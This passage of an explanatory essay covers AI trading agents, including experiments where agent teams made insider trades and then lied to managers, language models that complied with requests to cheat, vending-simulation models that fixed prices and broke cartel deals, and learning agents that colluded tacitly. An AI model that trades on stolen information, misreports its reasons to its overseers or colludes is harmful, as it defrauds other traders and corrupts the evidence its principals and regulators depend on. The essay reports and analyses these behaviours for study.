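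General training in honesty helped, even though none of the examples concerned insider trading. The share of team runs that ended in persistent lying, averaged over all instructions and pressures, fell from 62% to 30% after this training and to 15% after a second stage. In the second stage, the model wrote its own answers to new questions, so the corrections applied to sentences it was inclined to write. At every word, the researchers compared its probabilities with those of a smaller model they had already trained to be honest. If the larger model gave a misleading word a 50% chance and the smaller one gave it 5%, that word would add 0.5 × ln(0.50 / 0.05), or about 1.15, to the penalty that training tries to reduce.

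After this training, instructions still affected how often teams made the insider trade. Under the threat of closure, teams with ethical instructions made it in 6% of runs, and teams with ruthless instructions made it in 55%.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is among the strongest in late 2026. Size did not reliably predict behaviour. The larger Gemma model traded on the tip more often than the smaller one, but the larger DeepSeek model did so less often. The exact rates may have little relevance to the agent Ana connects to her brokerage account today. The effect of the instructions is more likely to apply to her agent, because users choose the instructions.

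### Whom insider trading harms

Suppose a company's shares cost $20 today, and tomorrow a bidder will offer $30 a share. Ana's agent learns this from a leak and buys 100 shares from Ben, who misses a gain of $1,000.

Ben had decided to sell before Ana's agent arrived. Without the agent, he would have sold to somebody else at about the same price, and that buyer would have made the $1,000. So the person who lost out may be that other buyer, a stranger who never finds out, rather than Ben.

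If a market maker sells the shares instead, at $20.02, and has to replace them tomorrow at $30, it loses $998. It has to recover this loss from other traders, just as it does when it loses money to snipers. If it meets one buyer with inside information for every 1,000 ordinary trades of 100 shares, it needs about one extra cent per share. The bidder may also suffer, because purchases based on the leak can push up the price of the company it wants to buy.

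The information in the tip also belonged to somebody. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a lawyer bought shares in a company that a client of his firm was planning to take over. The US Supreme Court accepted that secretly using such information for personal profit defrauds the people who entrusted it. Insider trading differs in this respect from order anticipation, which relies on public data.

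Henry Manne, an American scholar of law and economics, made the best-known defence of insider trading in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). He argued that insiders' purchases move prices towards their true value, that people like Ben would have traded anyway, and that trading profits are a good way to reward employees whose ideas make a company more valuable.

The argument about prices is strongest when the truth would otherwise stay hidden for a long time. If managers have been concealing losses for years, an employee who sells shares on that knowledge may save later buyers some money. A merger that will be public tomorrow is a weak example, since the price will soon be right anyway, and the insider wants it to stay wrong until the purchase is complete. Another problem with the argument about rewards is that insiders can profit from bad news too. An executive who could bet against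 the company would have a reason to let it fail, or at least to delay telling shareholders. The argument also fits this case poorly, because neither Alpha nor the colleague who passed on the tip had done anything to create the merger.

Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found in *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002) that the return investors demanded for holding shares fell after a country's first prosecution for insider trading, but not after it merely passed a law against it. Lower required returns make it cheaper for companies to raise money. But a country that begins to prosecute insiders may also be improving its markets in other ways, so this is only moderately good evidence for the ban.

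### What a loyal agent owes its principal

Even someone who accepts that insider trading is harmful might say that Ana's agent should look after Ana and leave Ben to look after himself. The law has long experience of people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and employees. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of common law that American courts often consult, sets out what such a person owes the principal. The main duties are:

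- to act loyally for the principal's benefit, without secret profits or undisclosed work for the other side;
- to stay within the authority the principal has given;
- to obey the principal's lawful instructions;
- to work with care and competence;
- to pass on information the principal would want to have.

By these standards, a human employee in Alpha's position would have failed the firm, even though the trade made money. The employee would have had no authority to make a trade that management disapproved of, and the false report would have withheld the fact the manager most needed.

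The case is harder when the principal wants the illegal trade. The duty to obey does not apply, because it covers only lawful instructions. An agent's authority comes from the principal's own rights. When Ana authorizes someone to buy shares for her, that person exercises her right to buy them, and the law treats the purchase as hers. If she has no right to trade on a stolen secret, she cannot give that right to someone else. Otherwise anyone could escape a prohibition by hiring somebody else to break it.

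Human agents are still responsible for what they do under orders. A broker who knowingly makes an illegal trade for a client can be liable along with the client.

The moral argument is similar to the legal one, because Ben took no part in the agent's promise to serve Ana and gave up nothing through it. A defence lawyer's special permissions are not a counterexample, because the legal system grants them, not the client.

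Software fits awkwardly into this law. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. Ana is therefore still responsible for what she tells it to do, although responsibility is harder to assign when nobody intended the conduct. But using a program removes a second person who might refuse. A human broker, unlike a program, would risk a career and possibly prison by using the tip, and might also be ashamed to do it.

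### Why people cheat more through machines

The first person seems to behave differently when that second person is removed. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others left the reporting to a program.

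The participants who delegated instructed the program in different ways. Some wrote explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a one. Some chose training data from earlier participants who had been honest or had cheated. Others only set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

| How people reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
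| Through explicit rules | 75% |
| Through a choice of training data | 50% |
| Through a goal on the dial | 12–16% |

People cheated most when they did not have to explicitly ask for it. Someone who turns the dial towards profit can get a false report without requesting one. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports the effect both when people chose to delegate and when they had to.

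In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, for either a human or a language model such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But when asked to cheat as much as possible, most of the human agents refused to do so, whereas the models usually did. Köbis and colleagues reduced the models' compliance by adding a prohibition that named the specific kind of cheating, but they usually could not eliminate it.

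Misreporting a die roll for a few cents is much less serious than securities fraud, and nobody in the main task lost savings. The models are also old now. The findings about people should last longer than those about the models, and they are uncomfortable for anyone who designs a trading app. Ana might never type "trade on inside information", but she could easily type "get me the best return you can". The single agents that Onyame and colleagues tested also made the insider trade far more often when their instructions merely stressed profit than when the instructions ruled it out.

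### What developers tell their models about other people

AI developers can restore some of the missing refusal through training. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*. The document defines Claude's "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts: Anthropic itself, businesses that build products with Claude, and users. Claude does not take orders from other people, but it should still consider their interests.

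In Anthropic's example of a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. If Claude were bargaining with Ben for Ana, it presumably could not invent a rival offer, but it could keep quiet about the highest price Ana would pay. It should treat messages from Ben's agent as information, not commands. It should be courteous if Ben's agent is, and may become suspicious if Ben's agent acts with ill intent.

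Claude should follow a business's instructions as an employee would follow a reasonable manager's, unless they involve a serious wrong such as breaking the law. Anthropic generally ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness, so Claude should refuse an instruction to use the merger tip. This guidance covers Claude models on general release, and Anthropic acknowledges that it does not fully fit some of its specialized models.

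Claude also serves principals other than its users, and it trusts some of them more. The legal scholar Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators. Agency law lets a human agent serve two principals with conflicting interests only if both know and consent. Publishing the order of precedence helps meet that condition, although many users will never read it.

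OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The document now has five guiding values, and two of them, minimizing harm and care, protect people outside the conversation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people those actions affect.

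Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new text that resembles the inside tip on a small scale. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. "Any means" does not include deceiving the airline, so ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

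OpenAI lets users override some of its rules, but not those at the top, or "root", level. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new versions of the rules in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the discussion of the root level now puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law. The rule about controlling side effects has moved from the root level to one that users can override. Ana should therefore be unable to authorize insider trading, but she could perhaps tell the agent not to worry about lawful harm to others, such as the $600 that order anticipation cost the pension fund. Moving the rule may change little in practice, because users could already authorize many side effects.

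thezvi reports two other additions that apply to the experiments. OpenAI's models should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden part, which would rule out having Maya supply the tip and Elena make the trade. The models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. A model that followed this second rule would have less reason to behave differently in Apollo's invented firm than in a real one.

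thezvi sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. The two approaches agree about the inside tip. They are more likely to come apart over lawful tactics that hurt people, where Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement and OpenAI leaves more to the user. Both documents describe what the companies want, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

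Publishing the agent's rules also helps people like Ben. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Ana can change her agent's instructions, but Ben can only find out what rules it is supposed to follow and complain if it breaks them.

### Should the agent serve its user and leave the rest to regulators?

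A defender of pure loyalty can raise several objections to these rules. Elected legislatures, not AI companies, should decide what traders owe one another. An agent that weighs other people's interests is also less predictable and easier to exploit. If Ana's agent makes concessions to people in need, Ben's agent will soon claim that Ben can't pay his rent, whether or not it's true. One agent's restraint may also achieve nothing, as in the speed race, where a firm that gave up its faster link mostly enriched its rival.

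This is largely right for ordinary competition, such as the race for the cheapest shares. The view has more trouble with the inside tip, because it makes obedience to the law a matter of calculation. Suppose Ana would gain $1,000. If regulators catch her, she has to give it back and pay a penalty of three times the profit, the maximum civil penalty in the United States. With a probability p of getting caught, her expected gain is

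1,000 × (1 − p) − 3,000 × p = 1,000 − 4,000p

This is positive whenever p is below 25%. Leaving aside prison and her reputation, an agent that considered only Ana's money would trade whenever it estimated the risk to be lower than that. Its defender could sensibly add a rule that the agent must always obey the law, but then the agent would no longer serve Ana alone.

The threat of enforcement was also an unreliable deterrent in the experiments by Onyame and colleagues. Single agents traded on the tip in 45% of runs when told that detection was unlikely, and in 22% when told that regulators were watching closely. For teams the rates were 67.5% and 61.5%, so deterrence alone would have stopped very few of them.

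Regulators depend on honest intermediaries, too. European law requires firms that professionally arrange or execute trades to report orders they suspect are insider dealing. Investigators look for the reason behind a well-timed purchase in emails, notes and testimony. An agent that gives its manager a false reason corrupts that evidence before any regulator asks for it. Leaving insider dealing to the regulators therefore makes their job harder if the agent is free to mislead the people they rely on.

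This doesn't mean Ana's agent should report her to the authorities. Agents acting for Robinhood's customers use its tools almost 30 million times a day, so if they wrongly raised an alarm once in every million uses, they would make about 30 false accusations a day. Refusing the trade and telling Ana why is a much smaller intervention. The broker already has legal duties and can look at the whole account, so it is better placed to decide whether to report anything.

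Lawful but harmful tactics are the most difficult, because refusing would impose the developer's morality on the user, while silently obeying would let the user profit without knowing how. The agent could instead describe the tactic and its likely victims, and ask for specific approval. Ana, who had only asked for a good return, would have to agree to "buy ahead of a pension fund and resell to it at a higher price". The die-roll experiments give some reason to expect this to discourage harmful tactics, since people cheated much less when they had to write the rule themselves. Some users would still approve the tactic, and some would click through without reading. An agent that trades every few milliseconds could ask only about its strategy in advance, not about each trade.

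## When rival trading agents learn not to compete

In the cases so far, agents did harm by competing too hard or by cheating, but they can also do harm by competing too little. If two rival agents both hold back, each earns more at the expense of the people who trade with them. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) report that agents in a simulated market learned to hold back by themselves, although they had no way to send each other messages.

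### The simulated market

The market runs in rounds. Each round has a new, short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, whose true value comes out at the end of the round. The traders are:

- two informed agents, standing for hedge funds with good research, which know the true value in advance;
- noise traders, who buy or sell for unrelated reasons such as needing cash, so that their orders are random;
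- investors who ignore the news, and simply buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above;
- a market maker, which sees the total of the informed and random orders, but not who sent them, and sets the price.

The investors who ignore the news could be amateurs trading on price charts, or pension funds and insurers protecting themselves against a risk.

An informed agent profits by buying when the true value is above the price, but every share it buys raises the price for both agents. Suppose the asset usually sells for $20, its true value this round is $21.20, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares the agents buy. Leaving the random orders aside, the agents earn:

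| | Agent B buys 400 | Agent B buys 300 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A buys 400** | A $160, B $160 | A $200, B $150 |
| **Agent A buys 300** | A $150, B $200 | A $180, B $180 |

If both agents buy 400 shares, the price rises to $20.80 and each makes 40 cents a share, or $160. If both buy 300, the price rises to $20.60 and each makes 60 cents a share, or $180. But each agent does better by buying 400 whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the speed race. Competitors would end up buying 400 each, while a cartel would choose 300.

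People find this kind of restraint hard to keep up. According to an article in HKUST Business School Magazine, informed investors are always tempted to abandon it for a quick profit, and they cannot easily check on each other.

### How the agents learn

The agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table of scores, with one entry for every order it could place in every situation. Here the situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's true value and the current true value. With 31 possible prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each round, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

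new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

- s is the situation and x is the order the agent placed.
- Q(s, x) is the score, an estimate of the total profit from placing order x now and the best-scoring orders afterwards.
- π is the profit the agent has just made.
- s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest score in the table for any order x′ in that situation.
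- ρ is the weight on future profits, 0.95 in the main experiment.
- α is the weight on the latest experience, 0.01 in the main experiment. A higher α makes the agent forget its earlier experience faster.

Suppose an order has a score of 3,500, which is what a steady profit of $175 a round is worth when ρ is 0.95. If the agent then earns only $75 from that order, and the best score in the next situation is also 3,500, the new score is 0.99 × 3,500 + 0.01 × (75 + 0.95 × 3,500), or 3,499. One bad round lowers the score by only 1, but a long run of them would lower it much more.

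The agent usually places the order with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens. These random trials are frequent at first, then become rarer until they stop after about 1.3 million trials of each order. The rival affects the agent only through prices and profits, and does not appear in the formula.

To measure collusion, Dou and colleagues compare the agents' profit with two benchmarks:

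Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If each agent in the example buys 350 shares, halfway between the competitive and cartel order sizes, the price is $20.70 and each earns $175. Δ is then (175 − 160) / (180 − 160) = 0.75, meaning each agent gets three-quarters of the extra profit it would earn in a perfect cartel.

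The simulated agents did about equally well. With little random trading, Δ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. As the researchers increased the amount of random trading, Δ fell and then rose again. Goldstein has since described the middle of the range as free of collusion, but the 2025 results show some collusion at every level of random trading. The agents came to collude in two quite different ways.

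### Low noise: a threat triggered by the price

When there is little random trading, a large price movement is a sign that somebody has traded aggressively. The agents learned to trade cautiously after a normal price and aggressively after an unusually large movement. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described a similar strategy for human cartels in 1984.

In the example, an agent that stops colluding earns $200 in that round instead of $180. If this sets off two rounds of full competition, it earns $160 instead of $180 in each. With ρ at 0.95, those later losses count as about $37 today, which outweighs the $20 gain. With ρ at 0.5, they count as only $15, so the agent gains overall. In the simulations, too, agents that gave less weight to future earnings colluded less.

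Neither agent reasons about threats. Dou and colleagues explain how the table of scores produces this behaviour anyway:

1. At first the rival's orders are random. Trading hard does better on average against such a rival, so both agents come to prefer it.
2. As the random trials stop, both agents trade hard all the time. Prices move a lot, profits are low, and the scores for orders placed after a large price movement sink.
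3. After a normal price, an agent still trades hard at first. But this leads back to the situation with low scores, so the score for trading hard after a normal price sinks too. Eventually it drops below the score for trading cautiously, which the agent has hardly updated. Once both agents switch to caution they earn more, and this raises the score for caution further.

The researchers tested this explanation by interfering with trained agents. When they disturbed the price slightly, the agents did not react. When they disturbed it by a medium, large or very large amount, the agents traded aggressively in the next round, about equally so in all three cases, as if the price had crossed a threshold. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single round, it gained and its rival lost. In the next round, both traded aggressively and did worse than usual.

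The best evidence came from removing the last round's price from the agents' tables. When the agents could no longer respond to that price, Δ fell to zero.

This strategy also needs many investors who ignore the news. Without them, the market maker concentrates on working out the informed agents' information. The agents then have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, and they can learn too little from the price about what a rival has done.

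### High noise: aggressive orders abandoned after bad luck

When random trading is heavy, an agent can tell little about its rival from the price, and threats don't work. The agents still held back from competing because of a flaw in how they learn.

Suppose both agents in the example buy 400 shares and the noise traders buy 1,400. The price jumps to $22.20, and each agent loses $400. If the noise traders had sold 1,400 instead, each agent would have made $720. The average is still $160, but good and bad luck affect the agent's learning differently. After good luck, it keeps placing the same order, and later results bring the inflated score back down. After enough bad luck, another order has a higher score, so the agent stops placing the first one and rarely finds out that its score is too low. Profits vary most on large orders, so the agent is most likely to abandon those.

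Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues report the same pattern among simulated fund investors that used Q-learning.

This time, when the researchers forced one agent to trade harder for a round, it gained and its rival lost, but the rival did not respond. Changing ρ made almost no difference, but changing α did. When agents forgot their experience very slowly, they had time to average out the bad luck, and Δ fell to between 0.1 and 0.2.

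A firm might want to fix such a flaw, because an agent that learns more accurately can take profits from a cruder rival. In a further experiment, Dou and colleagues let the agents learn which α to use. Unlike the firms in the speed race, which kept upgrading, the agents often settled together on cruder learning, although either could have gained by improving alone.

### What the other traders lose

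In the low-noise market, each agent earned about 54 units of profit, and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108 in total. The noise traders and the market maker roughly broke even. Most of the investors' loss would have occurred without collusion, because well-informed traders make money from uninformed ones even when they compete. If profits were 10% above the competitive level, collusion accounts for about 10 of the 108 units.

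With more noise, the investors who ignored the news lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. With still more noise, those investors gained 16 and the noise traders lost about 125. None of these people could have told from their own trades that the agents were holding back.

Collusion also made prices less accurate. When each agent in the example buys 350 shares instead of 400, the price stops 50 cents short of the true value instead of 40 cents. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of the informed orders by the variance of the random ones. If the agents always reduced their orders by one-eighth, as in the example, this measure would fall by 23%.

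Liquidity also fell. Informed agents that collude buy fewer shares on the same news, so each share they buy reflects bigger news, and the market maker has reason to move the price further in response to any order. Adding informed agents made the market more liquid and its prices more accurate. When noise was low, collusion also weakened once there were four or more informed agents.

### Agents that plan ahead

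The agents in these experiments only reacted to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second study by the same three researchers, who gave the agents a planning module that predicts how today's trades will affect later opportunities. They also added trend-followers, investors who buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling.

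Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $20 to $21. Two agents buy 500 shares each while the price is rising, at an average of $20.50. The rise attracts trend-followers, who push the price to $23, and the agents sell to them at an average of $22. Each agent makes $750, compared with the $250 it would have made if the price had stopped at $21. When the price falls back to $21, a trend-follower who bought at $22.50 has lost $1.50 a share.

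Planning this is harder than holding back. Once the price is at $23, each agent would like to sell before the other does, which would wreck a gradual exit. It is also hard to punish an agent that doesn't buy its share at the start, because without a bubble there is little profit to deny it. The agents still learned to create bubbles together without exchanging messages, by using combinations of price triggers. They did so when trend-following was strong, and this made prices more volatile. They also created bubbles in reverse, pushing prices too low.

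These agents had to act together, unlike the lone agent in the pump-and-dump experiment, so a regulator who examined any one of them might see only a trader that bought on good news and sold at a profit.

### Language models that agree on prices

Agents built on language models can collude by talking to each other. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, an online report of an experiment with eight-round auctions, the models had a messaging channel but no instruction to collude. Every model tested used the channel to negotiate and enforce minimum prices.

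The best-known tests come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has language models run simulated vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the standard test, in which a model buys stock, sets prices and deals with difficult suppliers for a simulated year, and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

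Price-fixing has appeared in the Arena throughout 2026, though not in every model to the same extent:

- In February, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel.
- In May, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next model but one still joined cartels, but less often. It also made less money.
- Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in a contest with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5. In other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, as Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports.
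- In July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, began coordinating prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol won that contest with about $7,400. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Breaking the agreement was dishonest towards the other two models, but customers paid less for drinks than they would have if all three had kept to it.

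The set-up encourages ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work for Anthropic, notes that the instructions in one Arena test threatened poorly performing agents with shutdown. The models also had information that their competitors were AIs, and may have treated the exercise as a game. They were not very good at the business either. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year in the standard test, where Opus 5 averaged $11,182. The results show that current models readily come up with price-fixing and will try it when nobody has forbidden it. They are much weaker evidence of how often a real shop's agent would do so, or how long a cartel of such agents would last.

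### Can there be collusion without an agreement?

The vending agents agreed on prices in writing, so few people would object to calling that collusion. The trading agents are a harder case. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, points out that "collusion" means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that the trading agents had no agreement, communication or intent, and Brown asks how there can be collusion without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent.

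Goldstein had in effect answered this a few days earlier. In *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025), he said that thinking of collusion as the result of communication is "clearly not the way to think about it" for algorithms. Regulators look for communication because people can rarely keep up a cartel without it. On this view, the agreement was only evidence of the harm, and regulators need other evidence when algorithms can do the same harm without an agreement.

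Dou and colleagues therefore define collusion by behaviour. The agents must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. This definition is clear but very broad. It covers the high-noise agents, which hold back only because they have wrongly learned that large orders lose money. People would not usually call it collusion if human traders all became timid after a bad year.

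In 2018, the legal economist Joseph Harrington raised the possibility of defining collusion more narrowly, as keeping prices high through a system of rewards and punishments. Only the low-noise agents meet that definition, since they retaliate and their extra profit disappears when they can't. Brown's objection is therefore much stronger against the high-noise result than against the low-noise one.

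Penn Today's *Defining AI collusion depends on consumer harm and algorithms* summarizes an essay by the legal scholar Giovanna Massarotto, who would rather ask whether algorithms harm consumers or just set prices more efficiently. Her approach would make the definition of collusion less important. But harm alone can't identify collusion, because the informed agents took most of the 108 units from other investors through ordinary trading.

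### From the simulation to a real market

The simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. In discussion slides with the same title as the paper, Yang, of the Swiss Finance Institute, doubted that real firms would train agents for that long, that conditions would stay the same, or that there would be enough data. At one round a second during American trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take about 8,500. At one round a millisecond, they would take less than a day and about eight and a half years. A firm could train its agent in a simulator instead, but the agent would learn not to compete with simulated rivals, and real ones may behave differently.

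Goldstein is more confident. He argues that experiments on algorithms transfer to the real world better than experiments on people, because an algorithm does not know it is in a laboratory. This is true of Q-learning, but it doesn't address Yang's main concern, whether the laboratory resembles the market. Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept.

The agents in the main experiments also used identical algorithms, which makes collusion easier. They still colluded when the researchers gave them different values of α, but real rivals may differ in much more. On the other hand, the experiments used the most basic form of Q-learning, and the low-noise agents colluded more when they could remember more. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025), agents with neural networks traded in a market calibrated to realistic data. They behaved broadly as a fully informed,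 rational trader would, although they did not match its results in every setting. So more capable learning is probably feasible in realistic markets, and it might remove the hot stove effect while making threats easier to learn.

Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) reported no sign of AI collusion in financial markets at that time. Goldstein explains that researchers cannot look for it properly because they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The closest real example is in retail, where Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

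### Cooperation that other people pay for

Cooperation between rivals is often good, but training agents to cooperate with each other is not enough to make them ethical, because their gains can come at other people's expense. In the speed race, two firms that both kept their old links would have saved $40 that was otherwise wasted, and harmed nobody. The agents face the same dilemma in the simulated market, but there cooperation raises their joint profit from $320 to $360, and the whole $40 comes from other traders.

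It is hard to say which act is wrong, though. No trader has a duty to buy 400 shares when it would rather buy 300. If only one agent holds back, it even loses $10, while its rival gains $40. If each small order is permissible, it seems that two should be permissible as well.

Joseph Heath's market failures approach permits profit-seeking because competition benefits other people, so it can't justify agents that profit by avoiding competition. This is a strong objection to retaliation, whose only effect is to make competing unprofitable. The objection is weaker against an agent that competes less aggressively by mistake, since it is already doing its best to compete.

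Philosophers disagree about whether people can do wrong together without meaning to. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases shared responsibility mainly on the intention to take part in something with others. A getaway driver shares the blame for a robbery because he drove in order to take part in it. Two firms that separately train agents for profit have no such intention, and may not know of each other. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference alone. Parfit's argument fits the agents better, but his examples concern people who could know about the set, and a firm may have no idea that its rival's agent has also learned not to compete.

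What the firm knows therefore matters a great deal. At first, nobody is to blame for the harm to other traders. But if the firm learns that its agent retaliates against competition and leaves it running because the profits are good, it is choosing to benefit from an arrangement it never agreed to. The firm can check by running its agent without access to past prices. If the extra profit vanishes, the agent was probably colluding.

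A colluding firm also has less excuse than a racing one. If a racing firm had held back, most of the benefit would have gone to its rival, but a colluding firm that makes its agent compete helps other traders immediately. If agent A goes back to buying 400 shares, its profit rises to $200 and the other traders' loss falls from $360 to $350. If B retaliates, A's profit drops to $160, but the other traders' loss falls further, to $320.

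### What competition law covers

American law mostly requires an agreement before it treats collusion as illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by watching each other, as "not in itself unlawful". European law also bans "concerted practices", which can fall short of an agreement, but it lets firms adapt to what they see their competitors doing, and the low-noise trading agents do only that.

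An older scandal shows the importance of evidence that traders communicated. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that market makers on Nasdaq, the American stock exchange, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the spread at 25 cents or more. The pattern aroused suspicion, and investigators also found recordings of traders pressuring others who had narrowed their spreads. The Justice Department settled with 24 firms in 1996. Learning agents could produce a similar pattern without leaving any such recordings.

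Dou (2025) noted in a talk that pricing algorithms have prompted lawsuits and calls for Congress to reform the law. Courts and legislators have so far concentrated on rivals that share software. In August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade simply by each licensing the same pricing program. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others into adopting its prices. Neither the ruling nor the law would cover two trading firms that train separate agents and never communicate. American competition law may not apply to finance at all, because the Supreme Court held in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) that securities regulation takes precedence where the two would conflict.

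The vending-machine cartels would be much easier to prosecute, because the agents put their offers in emails. A court might well treat those emails as the firm's own, because the program is its instrument, even if the firm said it never told its agent to fix prices. In this respect, existing law can deal with language models more easily than with the much simpler Q-learning agents, at least while the models discuss their plans in words people can read.

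Legislators could address silent collusion by banning algorithms that retaliate against competition. Regulators would then need access to firms' agents to test for retaliation by disturbing the price or forcing one agent to trade more aggressively, as Dou and colleagues did. A ban based only on high profits would be simpler to write, but it would also catch firms that profited from better research. Regulators also could not sensibly order a cautious trader to buy more shares.

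Changing the market instead of the agents could backfire. Noisier prices would hide rivals' trades and weaken the threats, but in the simulations heavy noise led the agents to hold back anyway. Adding competitors would be a safer remedy for collusion by threat, although the speed race showed that few firms may be willing to pay to enter.

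## When many agents sell at once: the 2010 flash crash and today's models

Agents can also damage a market without cheating or colluding. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, many trading programs together drove American share prices down by more than 5% in under five minutes. Each program was doing roughly what its owner had built it to do. Prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

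### How the crash unfolded

The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek debt, and many buyers had already withdrawn. The crash began in the E-mini, a Chicago-traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was then worth about $55,000.

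1. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Journalists later identified the firm as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts. They prefer to hold very little, so once they had built up about 3,300 contracts they began to sell as well.
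3. Few other buyers appeared, and the fast traders passed contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
4. By 2:45 the remaining bids in the E-mini were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when it reopened, and the price rose even though the program kept selling until about 2:51.

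The program's rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900. If fast traders then add 30,000 by trading with each other, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyers want to keep any. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same firm had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts in an earlier sale, when people also watched prices and the time.

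In *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) studied records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They found that the most active fast traders did not change how they traded when prices collapsed. These traders had always bought and sold quickly while holding a small inventory, which works well when others are selling small amounts but could not absorb 75,000 contracts.

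### A penny a share

The trouble then spread from futures to individual shares. Many market makers had programmed their systems to pause after unusually large price movements, so that staff could check whether the data were correct and how much the firm stood to lose. Each pause was sensible, but together they removed most of the bids.

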